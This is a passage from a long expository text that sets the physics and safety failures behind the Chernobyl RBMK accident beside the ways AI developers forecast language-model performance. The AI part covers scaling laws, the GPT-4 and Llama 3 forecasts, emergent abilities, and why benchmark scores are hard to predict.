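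Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a reactor with a graphite core seven metres high and nearly twelve metres across. Water flowed up through about 1,660 fuel channels and boiled on the way. Losing water weakens the chain reaction in the water-cooled reactors described earlier, but in an RBMK the graphite slows most of the neutrons, and the water's main effect is to absorb them. When steam bubbles, or voids, replace some of the water, k can therefore rise. Engineers call the change in k for a given change in steam the void coefficient. A positive one is dangerous because the rise in k increases the power, which makes more steam.

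The coefficient was not the same throughout a reactor's life. A new RBMK contained about 240 extra absorbers, and with these in place the coefficient was negative. As the fuel burned, the operators took the absorbers out so that they could use each fuel assembly for longer. Shteynberg's commission listed measurements from three reactors, in multiples of the delayed neutron fraction:

| Reactor | Void coefficient with many extra absorbers | Void coefficient with few |
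|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22 (211 absorbers) | +5.1 (32) |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16 (215) | +4.9 (39) |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38 (179) | +5.3 (40) |

Above a surplus of one delayed neutron fraction, prompt neutrons can multiply without delayed ones, so +5 was far more than enough for a runaway. Unit 4 had only one extra absorber left in April 1986.

The designers considered a break in a main coolant pipe the worst accident. In their calculation, k rose by about two delayed neutron fractions as the water began to boil away, then fell and ended up lower than at the start. This meant the reactor would shut itself down, so they did not examine how to shut it down after a leak. Calculations from 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave a rise of about five delayed neutron fractions when steam replaced all the water, so the original calculation had the wrong sign for the overall change.

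Accounts differ on what the designers expected in ordinary operation. The IAEA group wrote that the design papers gave a negative void coefficient, while Shteynberg's commission wrote that the designers had foreseen a large positive one and accepted it for the sake of economy. All the data the commission found applied to more than half of full power, and nobody had calculated or measured the coefficient below that.

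### Control rods that first raised k

Most of the reactor's 211 control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the neutron absorber. When an operator pulled the absorber out of the core, the graphite moved in and kept water from filling the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the graphite gave each of these rods more control over k.

The graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below. If the operators shut the reactor down, the absorber entered at the top while the graphite pushed the water out at the bottom. For a few seconds, k fell in the upper part of the core and rose in the lower part. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water below it, and a rod took 18 seconds to go in completely.

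The overall effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, because these began to absorb neutrons as soon as they moved. Operators expressed this as a margin, the equivalent number of fully inserted rods. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, the emergency shutdown reduced k strongly. With 15, it reduced k by less than one delayed neutron fraction in the first six seconds. With seven, it raised k for the first eight seconds.

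The operating rules required a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power, and an immediate shutdown at 15.

### The night of the test

The operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it spun down after losing its steam. They began reducing the reactor's power early on 25 April, but the grid controller asked them to wait, and they ran the reactor at half power for much of the day. Just after midnight, as they switched control systems, the power fell from 500 megawatts of heat to about 30, for reasons Shteynberg's commission could not establish.

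At low power, xenon built up and absorbed neutrons, as it had at Hanford. The operators withdrew more rods to compensate and got the power back up to 200 megawatts, 6% of the reactor's full output. The test plan had specified 700 megawatts.

The core was now in an unusual state. Xenon was concentrated in the middle, and the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves ran almost independently of each other. Nearly all the rods were out. Eight pumps were running instead of the usual six, and the water entered only about 3°C below its boiling point, so that a small rise in power could fill the lower part of the core with steam. (A contributor to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International disputed part of this explanation, arguing that the high flow had not brought the water closer to boiling at the inlet.)

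The test began at 01:23:04, and for more than half a minute nothing required anyone to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not determine. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, a signal indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst. The control rods stopped about halfway into the core.

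The IAEA group concluded that the rods had probably been decisive, but that nobody could be certain what had started the surge. The design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have done enough damage, and concluded that something else, such as a pump failure, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission rejected this conclusion because the institute could not guarantee that its methods were accurate. The commission added that in four years nobody had published quantitative proof of another cause.

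Calculations could not settle the dispute. By 1991 three Soviet groups had built three-dimensional models of the neutrons and the coolant. All three models showed the power shifting to the bottom of the core after the button was pressed, but none reproduced the alarms after three seconds. The groups knew the outcome and had five years to work on it, yet their calculated surges were 3.5, 9 and about 80 times the initial power, a spread of more than a factor of 20. The results depended heavily on how the power was distributed at the start. In one study, varying the initial distribution by 20% changed the power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting value, and the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from five to 40.

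### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, Leningrad 1, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing, in part because a government commission had written in 1976 about the extra k from steam. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system to counteract this effect. No RBMK had one before 1986. The operators at Chernobyl did not learn what had caused the Leningrad accident.

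In 1976 the designers decided to use slightly richer fuel, with 2% uranium-235 instead of 1.8%, and to add automatic control of the power in different parts of the core. But as the operators kept the new fuel in the reactor for longer, the void coefficient climbed back towards +5. In a 1980 study, the design institute noted that withdrawing rods made the coefficient more positive, and that at low power some parts of the core could become more than ten times as active as the average.

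The effect of the rods was discovered in late 1983, during the start-up of the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to Shteynberg's commission, physicists also measured it during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might raise k, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It recommended redesigning the rods, including the measured effect in analyses of possible accidents, and limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

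In February 1984 the chief design organisation told the power stations that it intended to let operators withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and to require the others to stay at least half a metre inside the core. This limit never entered the operating rules, and it would not have been enough. With the other 61 rods half a metre into a seven-metre core, the margin is only about four rods, far below the 15 at which operators already had to shut down. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the rods became dangerous would never occur.

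### What the evidence supports

Engineers knew the physics behind the Chernobyl disaster before it happened, whereas nobody had known the physics of xenon-135 at Hanford. They had measured the positive void coefficient from 1973 onwards, and the effect of the rods more than two years before the accident. They did not know how large the two effects would be together at 200 megawatts, an eighth of the lowest power for which they had data.

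The evidence that the calculations were inadequate is much stronger. The designers' calculation for a coolant leak had the wrong sign, and they had not calculated the void coefficient at low power. Suitable three-dimensional codes became available only shortly before the accident. Shteynberg's commission blamed outdated computers and a habit of disregarding conflicting results. Bad calculations help to explain why the designers underestimated the danger, but not why nothing was done after 1983, because the physicists at the Kurchatov Institute had recognised the danger from measurements, without an accurate code.

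The best-documented explanation, supported by dated letters and proposals, is that people who knew of the hazard neither removed it nor told the operators. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced measures they could have taken earlier, including more absorbers, a minimum margin of 30 rods and a ban on withdrawing rods completely. The IAEA group called the failure to correct the rods reprehensible. But poor calculations also contributed to the inaction. The designers knew what kind of danger they faced but not how great it was, and Shteynberg's commission concluded that they had never estimated the possible consequences.

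The group still criticised the operators, who had let the margin fall below the legal minimum and changed the test on the spot when they couldn't reach 700 megawatts. But no rule prohibited running at 200 megawatts. The operators thought the margin was for keeping the power evenly distributed, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. They also had no instrument that displayed it. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and they had no result for the last minutes before the test. After the accident, analysts at another power station, Smolensk, calculated it from the magnetic tape and got about eight rods. The same program gave 1.9 rods when they used a standard power distribution instead of the measured one.

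## GPT-4: what OpenAI predicted before training it

To forecast how its language model GPT-4 would perform, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained much smaller models, fitted curves to their results and extended the curves. It predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of computer code and its success rate on some short programming problems, and both forecasts came close. GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Chernobyl's designers, though they calculated badly, had equations for neutrons and steam, but OpenAI had no equations of that kind for GPT-4.

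### Computation, loss and a floor

OpenAI's curve for the loss has the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computation used to train a model, and L is the model's final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies that term by 10ᵇ. If b is −0.05, a tenfold increase removes about 11% of the term, and a ten-thousandfold increase removes about 37%. The constant a sets how large the term is for a given amount of computation.

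The loss cannot fall below the last term, c, because nobody can predict text perfectly. After the words "My sister's name is", for example, even an ideal reader has to spread the probability over many names.

The floor is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it, but leaving it out can make a forecast badly wrong. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows this with Pythia, a family of published models. A curve fitted to the smaller models without a floor predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.5 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error for the larger models from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% in a second version of the family.

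### How to spend a training budget

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the data or the computation. Doubling the parameters, for instance, lowered the loss by about 5%. Their formulas allowed the loss to keep falling toward zero, though the researchers noted that it would have to level off eventually.

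Developers wanted to know how large a model to train with a given amount of computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, so with fixed computation a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra computation mostly to make the model larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

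Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they chose nine budgets, trained models of various sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Then they extended the trend in these best sizes to larger budgets. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the budget calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They also fitted a formula that separates the two:

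L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, and a run ends with a lower loss if the schedule matches its length. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and had taken some of their losses from partway through. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

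Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This confirms that Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it. But comparing two models can't show that 70 billion parameters was the best size, and one of the three methods had estimated the best size at 40 billion.

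Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends over many orders of magnitude but still gave poor advice. The fault was in how they had trained their models, and the smoothness of the curves did not reveal it.

### The two GPT-4 forecasts

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale. It tested those methods with the forecasts in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

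OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4. None of the models behind either forecast used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, but used no partial results. It reported "high accuracy" and published a graph without giving a figure for the error.

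The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that require a model to write a short function in the programming language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the results over a group of problems and fitted

−(average log pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero if every attempt works and rises as the pass rates fall. This curve has no floor, so it implies that a model with enough computation would almost never fail.

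The method only works for problems that the small models can sometimes solve, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how the smaller models had performed. Before training ended, it registered forecasts that used only information from before the run. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published graph. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

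OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems, a capability people care about, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But it had selected problems on which small models already gave a measurable signal. OpenAI could not have used this method to predict a programming skill that the small models completely lacked, because it would have had no signal to fit.

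### Abilities that OpenAI did not forecast

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking based on the odds, not on whether the person won. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss accurately, but anyone extrapolating from the earlier models' results on this task would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than they did.

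The report contains no forecast of dangerous abilities. OpenAI identified risks such as help with cyberattacks by having experts test the model once it existed. The company also published no forecast of GPT-4's exam results. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI wrote that accurate forecasts of capabilities were important for safety, and that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training future large models.

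Outsiders could not repeat the test because OpenAI, citing competition and safety, withheld the model's size, training computation, data and training method. The graphs give computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's. In *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT 4*, a forecaster who had used scaling laws to predict the model's properties a month before its release reported that they could not check all the predictions because OpenAI had published too little.

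### Llama 3: from probability to test score

Meta disclosed far more about its own forecasts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers trained small models using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² arithmetic operations each and found the best model size for each amount of computation. Extending that trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations allotted to the flagship model suggested a size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. The exact size hardly mattered, because with large amounts of computation the loss changes little near the best size.

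The researchers also published a forecast of the flagship's score on the benchmark ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They first used only the small models to relate the computation to the probability that a model gives the correct answer. They then used an S-shaped curve to relate this probability to the share of questions answered correctly.

Using probabilities as an intermediate step is useful because a small model may choose no better than chance while the probability it gives to the right answer is already rising. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a newer family of models from an open research project, reports this pattern below about 10²¹ operations. The test scores of such models alone would show no trend to extend.

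The forecast for Llama 3 was slightly too low. Meta called it quite accurate over an extrapolation of four orders of magnitude, and the flagship used 3,800 times as much computation as the largest of the small models. But for the S-shaped curve, the researchers added models from the older Llama 2 family. The flagship used only about 50 times as much computation as the largest of those, so this part of the forecast was a much shorter extrapolation.

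The score was also easy to predict because it was near the maximum. After post-training, the flagship answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, and a version with 70 billion parameters answered 94.8%. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat that close to the top, so a considerable error in the predicted probability would have changed the predicted score very little. A benchmark on which the flagship scored 50% would have been a harder test of the prediction method.

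Because Meta published its curves, others could check them for mistakes. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), researchers recovered the losses of 133 training runs from a graph in Meta's paper. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), Czech, Xu and colleagues used Meta's data to examine the fitting method, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues. They found that the method gives slightly wrong answers even with perfect, simulated data. For Llama 3, the bias would have made the model too small and wasted about $1.4 million of computation, a small sum for a project of this size. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for GPT-4.

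### How far small experiments reach in 2026

Marin has since run an open version of OpenAI's loss test, publishing its models, data sources and code. Its Delphi family includes 81 small training runs. According to the description of one Delphi model, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less computation than training that model and came within 0.2% of its final loss. Similar forecasts have also worked outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions and then trained five larger ones, whose losses were all within 0.7% of the prediction.

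Other researchers had concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were too erratic for this purpose. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute the erratic results to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

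Small models need this search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. The search is practical because training a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters.

Some researchers had traced the dispute between the two earlier studies partly to disagreements over which parameters to count. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable law each time, so they consider tuning much more important. If they are right, a scaling law describes both the models and their developer's skill, and OpenAI's forecasts depended on it training GPT-4 as well as it had trained the small models.

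Tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data but had very different floors, so they diverged at larger scales. Assumptions about the floor could also reverse a practical decision. When the team compared two ways of arranging a network's layers, one appeared to overtake the other eventually if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The usual error bars are little help because they assume that the formula is right. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in simulations that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss too rarely when researchers extrapolate to more computation.

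Early measurements from a large run can help forecast the rest of it. Fermi's group similarly relied on nightly readings from the growing pile to find the critical layer. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast of the loss in Marin's largest run. The researchers froze the forecast on 25 August 2026, using data from the first 4% of training. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.022. The same method was off by 0.079 without the early measurements, and Marin's own scaling law, which used only smaller runs, was off by 0.058. The run crashed when it was about 15% complete, at a loss of 2.25, so the forecast of 2.03 for the end of training, with a range from 1.85 to 2.46, remains untested.

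### A correlation without conservation equations

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 do unevenly on the four questions from the beginning. The two quantities it predicted, the loss on its own code and an average over selected programming problems, were narrow. The evidence consisted of fitted curves, with no calculation from how the model works. The results OpenAI disclosed were good.

OpenAI's forecasts spanned a large increase in computation but little change in method. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computation as the models behind its loss forecast, while a large power station produces about 60 times as much heat as LOFT, the test reactor in Idaho. But LOFT also differed from a power station in its proportions and number of cooling loops, whereas OpenAI kept the training method the same and predicted the same kind of quantity that it had measured on the small models. Part of the achievement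 was the engineering that kept the method consistent as the models grew.

A conservation law supports a different kind of prediction from a scaling law, because it has no constants that engineers must refit for each power station, while a scaling law's constants do need refitting. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that some of theirs had no "fundamental meaning", because they depended on how text was divided into tokens. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that an exponent describes one family of models over the measured range, and that new data or a new training method can change the slope and the floor.

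If the energy in a reactor calculation does not balance, the engineer knows there is a mistake somewhere. But when a model's loss departs from the predicted curve, the developer cannot tell from the formula whether they made a mistake in training or the curve has stopped applying.

A scaling law is much more like the correlations inside a reactor code, and it can even be more accurate than some of them. Westinghouse's formula for the flow through a broken pipe was off by 13% on average, compared with 0.2% for Delphi's final loss. (The percentages flatter Delphi somewhat, because a large part of any loss is the floor, which hardly changes from one model to the next.)

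Reactor engineers, however, can often check whether the experiments behind a correlation covered the local conditions in a reactor, such as the Reynolds number. AI researchers have no accepted measure for checking whether a trend fitted to small models still applies to one 10,000 times larger. Engineers can also combine their correlations with conservation equations to calculate a cladding temperature, but AI researchers have no equations for calculating what a model can do from its loss.

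Theorists have begun to explain where the exponents come from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict them for a modern language model. Their own theory covers training in which the amount of data is the only limit. It starts from two properties of text:

- The next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty above the floor shrinks as n^−γ.
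- Tokens that are further apart are more weakly related. The strength of the relation falls as n^−β.

In a collection of P tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use earlier tokens only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for the remaining uncertainty shows that the loss approaches its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)). The scaling law's exponent, γ/(2β), therefore depends on the text and not on the model.

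The prediction matched the losses of models the team trained on two small collections, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within its reach, an assumption the team expects to fail for some simpler kinds of network. The team had to train models to measure γ, because counting word sequences directly would have taken far too much text. The exponent therefore still depends on experiments with trained models, though it no longer comes from fitting the scaling curve itself.

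Why the loss follows a power law is still an open question. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular explanation is that the data already contain power laws, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank. But Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments with artificial data in which the loss followed a power law even though the data had no obvious one. A theory that gave the correct loss for every model would still not explain OpenAI's other forecast, since the company had to fit a separate curve to predict how often GPT-4 would write a working program.

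## Emergent abilities: can performance on a task be predicted?

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's programming score only for problems that its small models sometimes solved. On many other tasks, small models had shown no sign of success. Nine months before GPT-4's release, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases from published results. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

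### Scores that jumped

Some of the best-known examples come from arithmetic. GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, even as its training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. At 13 billion parameters the score shot up. LaMDA, a family from Google, stayed near zero until it reached 68 billion. The benchmark MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, followed a similar pattern. These are some of the scales at which Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear:

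| Task | Model family | Training computation (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
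| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Some experts had already misjudged the task in the last row. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing at whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which kept GPT-3's general design, and more computation was enough for the largest version to do better than guessing.

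Wei and colleagues wrote that these thresholds could change, since a model trained on better data might acquire the same ability with less computation. They also raised what became the main objection to their own examples, which is that a test can hide gradual progress if it gives credit only for a perfect answer. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers had been improving while the scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that no one could tell from this improvement at what scale the scores would rise.

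### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) generalized this objection, arguing that models often improve smoothly and that the scoring rule creates the sudden jump in scores.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that probability rises from about 0.11 to 0.60. Longer answers make the effect stronger:

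| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all 10 are right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 | practically zero |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 | practically zero |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

To connect this to scaling laws, they assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. For an answer of L tokens, this gives

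−ln(accuracy) ≈ L × (N/c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is negative. The right side is just the loss per token times the length of the answer. In this idealised case the accuracy jumps, but anyone who plots its logarithm can predict the jump, which is roughly what OpenAI did for GPT-4. Real mistakes are not independent, as the three researchers acknowledged, though the formula still gave curves that looked like the published ones.

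They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on answers four or five digits long jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct them, and the improvement became gradual.

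The size of the test mattered too. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When the researchers added more questions, even the smallest model showed some ability.

To see how common such cases were, they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled. (*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the full list at 137.) More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway, but the researchers also ran a more direct test. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which adds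 up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose by giving image-recognition networks credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

### What a smoother score leaves open

How suddenly an ability appears does not determine whether it can be predicted. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mostly addressed suddenness. They already had the scores of all four GPT-3 models when they showed that a different measure gave a smooth curve. A forecaster would have to choose the measure first, fit a curve to the small models' scores, and record a prediction for a larger model before testing it.

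People who use a model also often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run. If a model's success rate rises from one in ten to six in ten, it has gained a new ability to its users, even if its chance of getting each token right rose smoothly.

Reactor regulators also use a threshold, the 2,200°F limit, but engineers compare it with a calculated temperature that varies continuously. An AI developer could similarly forecast the accuracy per token and work out the chance of a perfect answer from that, but the second step magnifies any error in the first. If the forecast is 95% and the true accuracy is between 93% and 97%, the chance of getting ten tokens all correct is between 48% and 74%, and the chance for a hundred tokens is between less than 0.1% and almost 5%.

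Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two tests, MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Performance began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. Forecasters can predict the loss fairly well, but to predict when performance will improve they also need to know the threshold, and it is hard to see how they could find it without a model that has already crossed it.

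*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. It measured each model by its worst loss on any single token of the answer, a measure with no built-in threshold. The results still fell into two separate clusters. If larger models behave like this, a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump that would have come at a different size with another seed, so a forecast should give a probability of success.

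The debate became more polarised in public than in the paper. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors wrote that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be artefacts, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The paper's explanation of the arithmetic results is convincing, but it applies to particular curves and gives no general way to predict the next one.

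### Why wrong options spoil multiple-choice forecasts

A year later, the same three researchers and six others studied why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of the score step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

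The calculation starts with the probability a model gives to the correct option, out of everything it might write next. On individual questions, this probability usually rose reliably with training computation. For ARC Challenge, the science test in Meta's Llama 3 forecast, the correlation with computation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The next step discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After that, the correlation was above 0.75 on only about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

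Performance on a multiple-choice task is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The Brier score also changes, from 0.48 to 0.72, although the probability of the correct answer is the same. So using the Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, does not make performance predictable.

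Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these shifts. Moving probability between wrong options affects the result only when one of them is probable enough to compete with the right answer. A forecaster can't tell how often that happens from the average probability of the wrong options alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as computation increased, which gives a forecaster some regularity to use. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster would need a separate prediction for every wrong option of every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone could make those predictions accurately.

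### Forty-six tasks re-examined

These studies explain how a forecast can fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) asked how often the trends are irregular in practice. They re-examined a 2024 study in which Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models of various sizes on several collections of text, tested them on 46 tasks and reported that language models scale reliably. Gadre's group related task performance to the loss on validation text, which researchers hold back from training to measure how well a model predicts.

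Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

- inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as the models get better at predicting text;
- nonmonotonic scaling, in which performance changes direction, for instance by rising and then falling;
- noisy scaling, in which performance improves overall but individual models scatter widely around the trend;
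- trendless scaling, in which performance has no visible relation to the loss;
- breakthrough scaling, in which performance stays flat and then climbs steeply along an S-shaped curve.

The irregular tasks were not obscure ones. They came from the same well-known benchmarks that developers use to compare models.

The choice of validation text could even reverse a conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When they measured loss on text from C4, the RedPajama models reached good performance sooner, but when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did. The test scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the loss values changed. A model trained on little code will have a high loss on code however well it answers questions about a conversation, so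 part of the apparent trend reflects how closely the training text matches the validation text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a passage, the two groups of models followed the same curve with one validation text and separate curves with the other.

Trends also differed between research groups. Another project had tested ten of the same tasks on models trained on some of the same text, but with different prompts, model designs and, in some cases, numbers of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Gadre's models gave a nonmonotonic trend and the other group's a clean one. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out another test, SIQA, because one version of the testing software marked the wrong answers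 as correct. The incorrect dimensions in the Godiva-IV benchmark were a similar problem, and in both cases a forecaster might have blamed the model for an error in the measurement.

The 39% figure describes one group's models and one kind of curve, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie, Hu and Cho used existing data from two projects, which may share biases they missed. The models were small by current standards, with at most a billion parameters in the second project, so some flat trends might begin to rise in larger models. They also said that their result applied to current practice and that better methods might solve the problem, as happened when neural networks became much easier to train. However, even the 18 smooth tasks are only promising candidates for forecasting, because the researchers fitted the curves to models that already existed.

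### Simple curves under controlled conditions

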